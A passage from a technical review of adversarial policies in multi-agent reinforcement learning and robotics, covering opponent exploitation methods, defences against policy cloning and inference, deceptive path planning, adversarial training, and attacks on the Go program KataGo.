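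Bui and colleagues claim that retraining makes victims more resilient to "any adversarial policies", but they report tests against only the ordinary opponent and the enhanced-copy attacker. They describe no fresh attack on the retrained victims. Fresh attacks defeated the runners that Gleave and colleagues had retrained, so the 91% shows only that the kicker learned to handle one particular attacker.

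### Adapting within a few games

An attacker could seldom get 35 million steps of practice against a physical victim, but it could practise against other opponents first. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, trained a program to adapt to any new opponent within a few games. (L2E stands for "learning to exploit".)

The program starts from a base policy with parameters θ. Against opponent i, it plays a few games and makes a small adjustment,

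θ_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ),

where L_i is the negative of the expected reward against that opponent and α sets the size of the adjustment. Training then changes θ to make the total of L_i(θ_i) over all opponents as small as possible. It therefore judges the base policy by how well it does after adjusting, not before. This approach, in which a program practises learning itself, is called meta-learning.

In rock-paper-scissors, the base policy ended up near an even mix of the three moves, but not exactly on it. Against an opponent that always played rock, it came close to always playing paper after three adjustments. A program that started from the exact even mix, the equilibrium policy, adapted much more slowly.

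L2E generates some practice opponents that remain hard to exploit even after the base policy has adjusted to them, and others that behave differently from those already generated. In a simple football game on a 6-by-9 grid, the base policy adapted less well when either kind was left out.

Wu, Li and colleagues compared L2E with a program that builds an explicit copy of a new opponent by recording its play and fitting a model to it, then trains a best response to that model. Both had three adjustments in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. Against an opponent that always called, L2E earned an average of 1.34 a game and the program with the copy lost 0.01. Against a stronger opponent that bet according to its cards, L2E earned 0.38 and the other program lost 0.13. Against a near-equilibrium opponent, L2E roughly broke even and the other program lost 0.36. A standard meta-learning method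 did better than L2E against an opponent that played at random, earning 1.27 compared with 0.42.

These results suggest that a copy built from very little data is a poor guide. But L2E had practised against many opponents beforehand, while the program with the copy, as described, started with no training. A copy already trained on many other players might also adapt quickly, so the comparison does not show that copying is the worse approach.

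A physical opponent could feasibly play as many games as L2E needs. Its settings specify 20 games against each opponent, so three adjustments would take about 60 games if the same number applies in testing. A kicker could practise against hundreds of simulated goalkeepers and face the real one only for the last 60 kicks. But L2E's tests covered only two poker games and the grid game, where a player chooses from a handful of moves. They do not show that three adjustments would be enough for a robot with a dozen joints.

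### Preparing from recordings alone

*Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where an opponent has recordings of the victim but cannot play against it before the match. The attacker has a simulator of the game and a fixed set of recorded situations and actions.

The obvious method is to copy the victim by behaviour cloning from recordings and train a best response to the copy. However, the recordings don't determine how the copy behaves in situations they don't contain. Training steers the attacker towards whatever the copy handles badly, including situations the real victim would handle well. Wu, Tang and colleagues call the copy's errors in those situations "fake weaknesses".

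A race in a maze illustrates the problem. Each player can run to one of several prizes, and larger prizes are further away. The first player to reach a prize wins it, and the other loses the same amount. In the recordings, the attacker runs for a distant prize of 256 while the victim reaches a prize of 64 first. A copy made from these recordings heads for the 64 whatever the attacker does, so the best response against the copy is to run for a closer prize of 16. But the real victim responds by taking an even closer prize of 4, and the attacker loses 4 instead of winning 16.

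The remedy is to assume the worst about everything that the recordings leave open. The attacker chooses its policy π to solve

max_π min_μ J(π, μ),

where J is the attacker's expected total reward and μ can be any policy that agrees with the victim's in the recorded situations. In the maze, the attacker then takes a prize of 1 that it is certain to reach first. If the recordings also show that the victim ignores a run for the 16, the same method goes for the 16.

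In practice, Wu, Tang and colleagues train the attacker and the copy against each other, a method they call constrained self-play. The copy tries to minimise

J(π, μ) + C · E[−log μ(a | s)],

where the average E runs over the recorded pairs of situation and action. The first term makes the copy play as well as it can against the attacker, and the second penalises it for departing from what the victim did. The constant C sets the strength of the penalty.

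Bui and colleagues' enhanced copy also combines imitation with opposition, but the attacker uses it for forecasts, whereas the copy in constrained self-play is a practice opponent. If the practice opponent is stronger than the real victim, the attacker becomes more cautious but receives no false forecasts. The restricted Nash response described in an earlier section lets the victim depart from the model with the same probability everywhere, while constrained self-play holds the copy to the victim's behaviour where there are recordings and leaves it free elsewhere.

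If the copy matches the recordings exactly and training finds the true worst case, the attacker can expect to do at least as well against the real victim as in training, because the real victim is one of the policies that the worst case allows for. When the match is only approximate, the paper's bound on the loss is

R_M · √(2δ) · (1 + 2γδ/(1 − γ)²),

where R_M is the largest possible total reward and δ is the largest divergence between the copy and the victim in the recorded situations. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 28 times R_M, so it guarantees as little as Bui and colleagues' bound does.

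The experimental evidence is better. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker controlled the runner and faced four independently trained blockers. In four situations from Google Football, a simulated football game, the attacker controlled a whole team against each of five opponents. The table gives average win rates for constrained self-play, for a best response to a cloned copy, and for ordinary self-play, which ignores the recordings. A defending team wins if it prevents a goal.

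| Contest | Constrained self-play | Best response to a clone | Ordinary self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, as runner | 78% | 64% | 56% |
| Three against one, defending | 61% | 40% | 30% |
| Three against one, attacking | 83% | 75% | 74% |
| Run, pass and shoot, defending | 59% | 47% | 46% |
| Counterattack, defending | 84% | 59% | 43% |

Constrained self-play had the highest average in every contest. It beat the best response to a clone in 17 of the 20 football pairings and tied in two, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In seven of the 20 pairings, the attacker that trained against the clone won less often than one that had never seen the recordings.

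Constrained self-play depended much less on the quality of the recordings. Wu, Tang and colleagues tested this in a simulated chase, in which three pursuers score by hitting a faster target. With only ten recorded episodes of the target facing pursuers that moved at random, the method scored 34.6, as good as training directly against the target (34.3) and better than ordinary self-play (29.7). The best response to a clone scored 21.3 with the same ten episodes and 27.8 with 100 episodes of the target facing skilled pursuers. When the attacker controlled the target instead, knowing the pursuers' behaviour helped little, and even direct training barely improved on ordinary self-play. The restricted Nash response did worse than constrained self-play with every set of recordings and at every tested level of trust in the model.

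The method is harder to use against a physical robot, mainly because it needs a record of the victim's actions as well as the situations the victim faced. A film of a match does not record those actions. An opponent could try to record simpler choices, such as which way a goalkeeper dives after each kind of run-up, but would then need a simulator in which those choices lead to realistic movements.

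## Making a policy hard to copy or predict, 2019 to 2026

Every copy depends on a record of what the victim robot did, and the robot's owner can partly control that record. The owner can vary the robot's actions, train it so that a copy performs badly, keep it away from places where observers would learn most, or mislead observers about where it is going. These defences protect against different threats, so one that stops a rival company from using a stolen policy may do nothing to stop an opponent from predicting the robot's next move.

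### Random choice among nearly equal actions

Behzadan and Hsu, who had shown how to attack a policy through a copy, also proposed a defence called constrained randomisation. In each state s, the robot finds the action a* with the highest estimated value Q(s, a*). It then lists every alternative a whose estimated loss stays under a limit Ω,

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) < Ω,

and picks at random among a* and the listed alternatives.

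The paper's text describes this rule, but the inequality in its printed algorithm is reversed and would admit only the alternatives that the limit should exclude. With the three routes worth 10, 9 and 5 from the section on patrols, and a limit of 2, the rule in the text chooses evenly between the routes worth 10 and 9. This gives an average of 9.5 and one bit of entropy, close to the maximum of 1.11 bits for a mixture with that average. The printed rule chooses evenly between the routes worth 10 and 5, which gives an average of 7.5.

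Behzadan and Hsu did not test the method. The limit applies to each decision separately, so losses add up over a task. A robot that takes 100 steps with a limit of 0.1, and has two acceptable actions at each step, could lose up to 5 points. The rule also relies on accurate values for actions the robot seldom takes, which are the ones it has the least data on.

Even if it works as intended, constrained randomisation does little to stop an opponent from copying a policy. A copy trained on recorded behaviour learns which actions are acceptable and chooses among them in the same proportions, so it should perform about as well as the original. Randomisation does more to prevent prediction, because an observer facing two equally likely actions can be right only half the time.

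### Several good policies with a bad average

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, set out to make the copy itself perform badly. The owner trains several policies, called experts, for the same task. Before each run, the robot draws one expert at random and follows it to the end. The attacker's recordings contain situations and actions, but not which expert was in control. Behaviour cloning therefore learns an average,

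π_o(a | s) = Σ_i p(i | s) π_i(a | s),

where π_i is the policy of expert i and p(i | s) is the probability that expert i was in control when the robot was in state s.

The aim is to make the expected reward of π_o as low as possible while the ensemble still earns at least a chosen minimum. In practice, training maximises

J = E_ensemble[r] − β · E_π_o[r],

where r is the total reward of a run and β sets how much weight the owner gives to harming the clone. No clone exists during training, so the program imitates one by redrawing the expert at every step. It adjusts the experts to earn more when one of them controls a whole run and less when control keeps switching.

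Zhan and colleagues tested two experts on a 10 by 10 grid. The robot starts on a random square, can move in four directions or stay still, and loses one point per step until it reaches the top-left corner. An optimal policy scores −9 on average. With β = 0.6, the ensemble scored −15.27, and a clone trained on a million recorded steps scored −45.18. The clone lost about five times as many points as an optimal policy but only about three times as many as the ensemble, which took 70% more steps than necessary.

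The comparison with ordinary ensembles shows that having several policies is not enough. The table gives average scores. Zhan and colleagues stopped training the ordinary ensembles early to match either the protected ensemble or its clone.

| Ensemble | Its own score | Its clone's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against cloning | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary, matched to the protected ensemble | −16.74 | −16.67 |
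| Ordinary, matched to the protected ensemble's clone | −44.59 | −44.52 |

### Why some runs have to fail

A clone of any ordinary ensemble earns the same reward on average as the ensemble, provided it has enough data and every run continues until the robot reaches the goal. The clone then takes each action in each state in the same proportions as the ensemble, so it visits each state equally often on average. Suppose the goal is one of four squares in a ring, and one expert always goes clockwise while the other always goes anticlockwise. From a random starting square, each expert takes two steps on average. The clone sometimes turns back, but on each square it tends to follow the expert that passes there more often, and it also takes two steps on average.

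The protected ensemble's advantage must therefore come from runs that the time limit cuts short. Zhan and colleagues point to two squares beside the goal where the experts stay put and have an expected score of −100, the lowest possible. A clone learns to stay there too, and a robot can enter the corner only through a neighbouring square. The scoring may widen the gap, because it caps the expected time from each starting square at 100 steps, rather than the length of each run. A clone that occasionally gets stuck for several hundred steps therefore loses more than it could in a real run. An owner who used this defence would have to accept that the robot sometimes fails to finish its task, which is worse than taking a few extra steps.

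### Protection against theft and against anticipation

A clone that does the task badly can still predict the robot's actions well. Because behaviour cloning fits the recorded actions as closely as it can, the averaged policy is, with enough data, the best forecast available to an observer who considers only the current state. If the two experts are deterministic, the forecast is certain when they agree, and the likelier action is right at least half the time when they disagree. Guessing at random among the grid's five actions would be right a fifth of the time. The ensemble may protect its owner from a rival who wants to use the policy, but an opponent can still learn from it to anticipate the robot.

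An observer with memory can do better, because the robot keeps the same expert for the whole run. Suppose one expert goes left 90% of the time in certain states and the other only 10%. One move left raises the probability that the first expert is in control from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. With two experts, the random draw adds at most one bit of uncertainty to a run, however long it is. Redrawing the expert at every step would add more, but the robot would then be following the averaged policy, and training has made that policy perform badly.

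Zhan and colleagues tried training ensembles against an observer with memory, a recurrent network that uses the run so far to estimate which expert is in control. In these preliminary tests, the ensembles performed either optimally or very poorly, and in both cases the clone did nearly as well as the ensemble. They concluded that an observer with a strong enough model should be able to imitate any policy. They left out attackers who use inverse reinforcement learning or adversarial imitation because they thought running other policies in the environment may take a lot of resources. Many of the attackers in earlier sections could do this in a simulator.

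Later work on robot policies that resist cloning appears scarce. The watermark of Amir and colleagues can help an owner recognise a stolen policy, but it doesn't prevent anyone from copying the policy or using a copy to predict the robot's behaviour.

### Giving observers less to learn from

An owner who can't make a copy useless may still be able to slow down the copying. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a robot that must reach a target with a required probability while an observer watches it in certain states. From the moves, the observer estimates the probability p_q of going to each possible next state q. One observed move from state s leaks

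ι(s) = 1 / Σ_q p_q(1 − p_q).

An even choice between two directions has a leak of 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and a 90–10 choice has a leak of 1/(0.09 + 0.09) = 5.6. If the robot always moves the same way, the leak is infinite, because one observation is enough to learn the habit. The method minimises Σ x(s) ι(s), summed over the watched states, where x(s) is the expected number of visits to state s and ι(s) is the leak there. Like entropy maximisation, this is a convex problem.

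The total leak depends on how often the robot visits watched forks as well as how random each move is. In one small example, one branch of a watched fork leads to a second watched fork. If the robot chooses evenly at both, the total leak is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The best policy takes that branch only 38% of the time, which makes the first choice slightly easier to estimate but reduces the total to 2.88.

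Karabag and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of any unbiased estimate for a watched state s is at least

Pr(the robot visits s)² / [x(s) ι(s)].

For a fork that the robot passes once per run, choosing either direction with equal probability, this is 0.5 after one run and 0.005 after 100 independent runs. The second value corresponds to a standard error of five percentage points for each direction, so the method only delays a patient observer. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's policy never changes and that the observer has no other information. An observer who assumed an even choice from the start could be right without watching the robot at all.

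Maximising the entropy of the robot's path can make this kind of estimation easier. Karabag and colleagues compared the two aims on an 11 by 11 grid, using Savas and colleagues' method to maximise entropy. When the expected run length was limited to 15 steps, the two policies behaved similarly. With limits of 60 and 120, the robot following the maximum-entropy policy took many different paths and passed the watched squares more often. Each move revealed less, but the observer saw enough moves to learn the probabilities.

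Hiding individual moves can also leave the overall route predictable. In a larger test with four regions connected by bridges, the policy that was hardest to infer randomised its steps but always left a region by the same bridge. Karabag and colleagues added a penalty for predictable exits, which made the robot vary which bridges it used but raised the expected number of observed moves from 82 to 98.

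### Misleading observers about the destination

Deceptive motion conceals where the robot is going. Its usual model of an observer comes from work by Anca Dragan and colleagues on legible motion, which lets people infer a robot's goal early. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, use the same model. An observer who expects efficient movement gives each goal G a probability proportional to

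P(G) · exp[C(S, G) − C(Q, G)],

where P(G) is the probability before the robot moves, S is the starting point, Q is the current position and C is the lowest cost of getting from one place to another. Goals that have become cheaper to reach therefore look more likely. Suppose the cost is the distance in metres and the robot starts 5 metres from each of two equally likely goals. When it is 3 metres from one and 4 metres from the other, the nearer goal has a probability of e²/(e² + e) = 73%.

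The legibility of a path is the average probability that an observer gives to the robot's true goal, with earlier moments counting more. In 2014, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa adapted this score to design three kinds of deceptive path. An exaggerating path heads for a decoy before turning to the true goal, a switching path alternates between goals, and an ambiguous path keeps all the goals equally likely. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends exaggerating and ambiguous paths to moving decoys. The robot takes the decoy's movement into account until it turns to the true goal.

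A path that scores well under the model does not always fool people. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a study in which people saw part of a path and guessed the destination. A path computed by gradient descent, a method taken from Dragan and colleagues, revealed the goal after a quarter of its length. Two other methods still misled people halfway along. One used linear programming to find the best path over the whole environment, and the other visited the nearest decoy first. Gradient descent may have done worse because it started from the shortest path and made small improvements.

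These methods optimise deception against an assumed observer, and their main drawback is usually a longer path. They are not guaranteed to work against someone who learns from previous runs. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) already assumed that people would not be fooled by the same path twice, and added a version in which the robot turns back to the other target at the last moment.

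Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested how long deception lasts. Their simulated observer, a neural network, saw the first 40% to 60% of each path and predicted which of five goals the robot was heading for. After each run, it was trained on the complete path and the true goal. Over 400 runs, it got better at predicting the goals of planners that used a fixed method of deception. A planner that adjusted to the observer after every run also became less effective, because it was always responding to a version of the observer that had since improved.

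Cao and colleagues' planner also learns how the observer changes from run to run. It kept the probability of the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. In another test, pirates tried to catch the robot by heading for the predicted goal. As the observer gained experience, captures increased for every kind of robot, but most slowly for the one using the new planner.

The new planner receives the observer's prediction after each run, but a real opponent would have little reason to reveal its prediction. The defender might be able to infer the prediction from how the opponent moves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a related technique, inverse filtering, which estimates an adversary's beliefs from its actions.

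### Hiding the reasons for an action

A victim can also try to hide the goals or limits that inverse reinforcement learning would infer from its actions. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studied this defence using a simulated radar that adapts its signals, not a robot. The attacker sends a series of interfering signals, or probes. Probe k determines the usefulness u_k(β) of each possible radar signal β. The radar sends the most useful signal β_k whose cost g(β_k) is within its budget γ_k. The attacker knows u_k, observes β_k, and tries to work out the cost function g.

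A proposed cost function fits the record if there are positive numbers λ_k such that, for every pair of probes j and k,

g(β_j) − g(β_k) − λ_k[u_k(β_j) − u_k(β_k)] ≥ 0.

This means if β_j would have been more useful than the signal the radar chose for probe k, it must also have cost more, because otherwise the radar would have chosen it. The smallest value of the left-hand side is the margin by which a cost function passes the test.

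The radar hides its true costs by deliberately departing from its budget, so that the true cost function passes by a smaller margin and looks less convincing to the attacker. It makes the smallest total squared change in its budgets that reduces the margin to at most 1 − η times its original value. At η = 0 it changes nothing, and at η = 1 the true cost function no longer passes with any margin. More masking requires larger departures, but in a simulation with 100 probes, small departures masked the true costs considerably.

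If the radar knows each u_k exactly, a solution to this problem guarantees the chosen reduction in the margin. If its estimates are noisy, the probability of failure is at most Φ(c)^K, where K is the number of probes, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and c depends on the problem and the noise. With 100 probes, this bound is 10% for c = 2 but 87% for c = 3. As printed, c increases as the noise falls, so the bound becomes weaker as the radar's estimates improve, other things being equal.

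Neither result limits how accurately the attacker can forecast the radar's signals. The radar actually sends the masked signals, so an attacker who clones them can still predict its responses to similar probes. The attacker would be more likely to make mistakes with unfamiliar probes, where a forecast depends on knowing why the radar chooses its signals.

Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the masking, and leave the case of an attacker who does to future work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already modelled a similar contest as a zero-sum game in which only one player knows the true objective. They derived an equilibrium policy for that player, which allows for an opponent who expects concealment. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a newer attack, in which a target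 learns the objective of a radar while the radar is still chasing it.

### People who need to predict the robot

A robot that is hard for opponents to predict can be dangerous to people nearby. Zhan and colleagues remark that an unpredictable robot should not be deployed with humans. Someone walking towards a robot needs to know which side it will pass on, and a worker beside a robot arm needs to know which object it is reaching for. The shortest path often does not make this clear, so a legible path may curve away from the other possible goals at the start to let an onlooker rule them out.

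Yammanuru and colleagues define illegibility as one minus legibility, so raising one for a given observer lowers the other by the same amount. They developed a planner for robots watched by both friends and opponents, and tested it in a simulated flat space without obstacles. In one case, where the friend and the opponent could see different but overlapping areas, the planner raised the friend's legibility score from 0.44 to 0.54 and kept the robot entirely out of the opponent's sight.

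The planner did much worse when the friend could also see everything the opponent could see. When it prioritised deceiving the opponent, the opponent's score fell from 0.43 to 0.37, but the friend's score also fell, from 0.44 to 0.37. On a football pitch, opponents, referees and bystanders have much the same view of the robot. Robots on the same team can share their plans by radio, but the people around them have to rely on what they see.

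The conflict is smaller if the robot randomises only choices that do not affect anyone's safety. A robot goalkeeper can choose its side at random and still stop the same way whenever a person comes close. A delivery robot can vary the streets it takes to hide its route, but it should pass pedestrians consistently.

### What balance and momentum allow

A legged robot can't turn a random choice into movement immediately. To accelerate sideways without falling, it has to press on the ground to one side of its centre of mass. In a simple model where the body stays at a constant height, the acceleration is gd/h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the sideways distance between the point of pressure and the centre of mass, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With d = 0.15 metres and h = 0.8 metres, the acceleration is about 1.8 metres per second squared.

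At that rate, a half-metre sidestep that starts and ends at rest takes about one second. The robot can therefore make at most about one random choice between left and right per second, or one bit, even if its policy issues commands fifty times a second. It moves the first five centimetres in about 0.23 seconds, so an opponent who notices a shift of that size has roughly 0.8 seconds to respond before the sidestep is complete. A robot already running at 2 metres per second has even fewer options, because with the same acceleration it needs about 1.1 metres to stop, so an opponent can rule out any sudden reversal.

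## Training a policy that is safe to know, 2017 to 2026

A running robot can hide little of what it will do next, so its owner might stop trying to keep the policy secret and instead train one that opponents gain nothing by knowing. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy has this property. If J(π, μ) is the robot's expected score when it follows policy π and its opponent follows μ, the equilibrium policy is the one that achieves

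max_π min_μ J(π, μ).

The minimum covers every policy the opponent could use, including a best response worked out from a perfect copy of the robot's policy. The robot can therefore expect at least this score, the value of the game, against any opponent. The goalkeeper that dives each way equally often is the simplest example.

This only works if the result of the random draw stays hidden. A goalkeeper that leans before the shot loses the advantage, however well it chose its probabilities. Many designers switch off a policy's noise at deployment, but the owner can't do this if the equilibrium requires a random choice.

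Nobody can calculate the exact equilibrium for a moving body. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) explains that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions. Researchers therefore approximate the equilibrium by training two sides against each other. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) lists several ways this can fail. Self-play approaches an equilibrium if every round of learning finds a best response, but learning may get stuck at a poor response, and the network may be unable to represent the best policy at all. In games where every strategy loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policies may cycle without converging. For a robot, there is also the problem that training finds at best an equilibrium of the simulated game, in which the floor and motors differ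 from the real ones.

### Testing with a fresh attacker

Researchers test how exploitable a finished policy is by freezing it and training a new attacker against it, as Gleave and colleagues did with their retrained runner. The attacker's score minus the value of the game is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist. In a game where both sides have the same options, the value is a 50% win rate, so if an attacker wins 90% of the games, the victim's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points.

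A failed attack proves much less. If the attacker wins only 30% of games, the victim may be close to equilibrium, or the attacker may have trained too briefly or got stuck. It therefore helps to know how much training the attacker had. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call a policy robust by this measure if beating it takes a large amount of computation. Their two other standards are that the policy should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, and that it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by using more computation during play.

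### Training against pushes

Pinto and colleagues trained simulated bodies against a second network that pushes them. For a two-legged walker, this attacker applies forces to both feet, and its reward is the negative of the walker's. Training alternates between the two, improving one while keeping the other fixed. They mainly wanted to prepare policies for the real world, reasoning that an error in a simulator acts like an unexpected force. Higher friction, for example, adds a force on the foot against the direction of motion.

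The designer has to choose how hard the attacker can push. The pushes must be strong enough for the walker to learn from them but weak enough that it can still move. Within that range, the attackers learned sensible tactics. For example, when a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the attacker pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would only have required the cart to slow down.

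Even without pushes, the best walker trained this way scored 8% more than the best one trained by the same algorithm without an attacker. HalfCheetah, a running body, gained 7%, while a hopping body and a swimming one lost about 1%. The policies trained this way also performed better under changes in mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues then froze the policies and trained new attackers against them. The policies trained against pushes again did better.

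But the new attackers were similar to those in training and could only push. The walkers observed only their own bodies, so the experiments don't show whether training against pushes would help against an opponent that misleads its victim, such as the blocker that lies down.

*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) replaced the invisible push with a second robot arm. An arm trained against this opponent picked up a block in about 50% of attempts while the opponent interfered, compared with about 30% for an arm trained by the ordinary method. Both arms faced the opponent that the first had trained against, so the comparison may overstate how well the first arm would do against a new opponent.

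### People as attackers

People can often see immediately how to make a robot drop something. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), Duan, Wang and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to pull objects out of a simulated robot's grip by pressing keys for one of six directions. The robot received a reward of 0 for a failed grasp, 1 for a grasp that held, and 1 − α if the person pulled the object away, where α is the penalty for losing it. Each volunteer worked with one of five objects for about ten minutes. The experimenters asked them to make the robot fail and did not mention that it was learning.

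The researchers then tested every policy with 50 grasps, each followed by a pull in a random direction. The table shows how often the robot still held the object. The figures for human attackers are averages over five volunteers.

| Object | Trained alone | Trained against people | Trained against a simulated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4% | 40% | 38% |
| T-shape | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 36% | 38% |
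| Round nut | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| Stick | 18% | 67% | 54% |

Training against people who pulled at the object helped most with the bottle and the stick, which the robot could lift without holding them firmly. When a robot trains alone, a loose grip counts as a success, so the training does not push it towards a better one. The half-nut was easy to hold firmly in the right place, so the robot learned nothing new from having people pull at it.

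Duan and colleagues expected people to be better attackers than a program learning by trial and error, but found no significant difference. For the bottle, a pull in almost any direction worked, so knowing where to pull was no advantage. At least one volunteer stopped using the pulls that were hard for the robot to resist, apparently to help it. In a harder version with all five objects in random positions, one of the researchers played the attacker for 200 grasps. After this training, the robot held on 34% of the time, compared with 22% after training against the simulated attacker, but this result comes from a single expert.

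The tests used random pulls and did not include a new attacker, so they show only that the grips became firmer in general. Someone who looked for the weakest direction would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### Populations of attackers

A victim that trains against one attacker may learn to beat only that one. Czempin and Gleave therefore trained a victim against a population of opponents. The opponents initially differed only in their random starting points, and each learned separately. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a fixed victim and improving the victim against all of them. The researchers then froze each victim and trained fresh attackers against it for up to 50 million steps, twice as long as the victim had trained.

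In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. An attacker trained from scratch overtook a victim trained by self-play after fewer than 15 million steps on average, though some victims were much harder to beat than others. When the victim had trained against 80 opponents, the attacker still overtook it on average, but needed almost twice as many steps. This defence took 81 times as much training as self-play, because all 80 opponents had to train for as long as the victim.

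After about 20 million steps, attackers' average scores began to fall against self-play victims but kept rising against population-trained ones, which seems to favour self-play. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against self-play victims is less stable. That instability would do little to protect the victim, because an attacker can save its best version and use that.

The other game, Simple Push, gives a clearer example of how a victim can learn to ignore a distraction. The victim has to work out which of two landmarks is the real target by watching its opponent, who knows which it is. Attacks failed in the original game but succeeded after the researchers let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore. Training against just two opponents made the victim much more robust. New attackers then had to train for at least as many steps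 as the victim had before they did better than its training opponents. Training the victim against more opponents brought no further benefit.

Averaging over a population of attackers can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a robot trains against ten attackers, nine of which are harmless while the tenth makes it fall 90% of the time. On average the robot falls in only 9% of bouts, but a real opponent would always use the tenth attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) found evidence of this problem when it tested policies against attackers newly trained to minimise the policies' rewards. Its method did better than an earlier one that averaged over all the attackers, and it concluded that such averaging may reduce robustness.

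### Guarantees from control theory

Control engineers can sometimes prove that no attacker will do more than a certain amount of damage. Pinto and colleagues took their idea from H∞ control, which measures how much a system amplifies disturbances. If w_k is the disturbance at step k and y_k is the resulting error, such as how far the robot strays from its intended path, the squared H∞ norm is

sup Σ‖y_k‖² / Σ‖w_k‖²,

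where the supremum is the highest value that any sequence of disturbances can reach. Suppose that a robot starts without error and has a norm of 2. Pushes whose squared sizes add up to 5 can then never cause squared errors that add up to more than 4 × 5 = 20. This holds for every attacker, including one who knows the controller perfectly, so nobody has to train an attacker to check it.

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that such calculations are tractable only for low-dimensional systems. Neural network methods can handle larger ones, but training them is often unstable. An attacker without limits can always increase the robot's cost by pushing harder, and it may learn faster than the robot does.

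Lee and Lee limit the attacker by having it maximise the ratio of the robot's cost to the squared size of the disturbance. Doubling every push then increases the ratio only if it more than quadruples the cost. Taken literally, this ratio would be highest for an attacker that barely pushed, because the robot's cost stays above zero when the pushes almost vanish. The program adds 1 to the estimates it divides by, which weakens this incentive when the pushes are small.

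In a simulated task with two linked poles on a cart, the method had the lowest cost of those compared at every level of force, including one stronger than any used in training. It also did best for eight of nine combinations of masses not used in training. Its advantage was smaller with a single pole. But the ratio describes only one robot facing one attacker, not the worst that any attacker could do, and Lee and Lee state that it gives no formal guarantee. Even a proven limit on the effect of pushes would not cover an opponent whose movements mislead the robot.

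### Go as a test case

The runners that Gleave and colleagues attacked were not especially good at their game, so more skill might have protected them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, tested this in 2022 on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The length of that search is measured in visits, the number of search steps per move.

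In most of the successful attacks, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring and loses it. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, the original attacker beat an undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs could beat the attacker. A later version of the attack still worked when KataGo used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

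Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. The first, which KataGo's developers had adopted, started a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions containing such rings. The second was a simulated arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest attacker, which then trained against the improved program. The third replaced KataGo's network, which builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

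The table gives the win rates of attackers retrained against each defended program.

| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
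| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The program trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat it in other ways. One used a larger ring. Another got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from recapturing. That attacker won 91% of games, and training it took 6% as much computing as training its victim.

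The nine-round defence made the program harder to beat but not safe. An attacker that had not taken part in the arms race, trained with less than 5% of the victim's computing, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker from the arms race trained for longer and won 42% even at 65,536 visits. Winning less than half the games doesn't prove that the program is exploitable when it searches this much, but the program still lost often to a tactic that people can easily defend against.

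The arms race also shows that a failed attack can make a program look more robust than it is. The programs from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds seemed robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly, but the final attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

The vision transformer had the same weakness, which ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays equally strong opponents that evaluate positions the same way may never have to evaluate a ring correctly.

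### What carries over from Go to robots

In Go and in the simulated robot games, defenders could easily learn to beat a known attack but remained vulnerable to new ones. The owner of a football robot can therefore train it to run past a blocker that lies down, but should expect an opponent with enough practice to find another attack. KataGo was vulnerable despite its great skill, so a robot that beats every ordinary opponent may be too.

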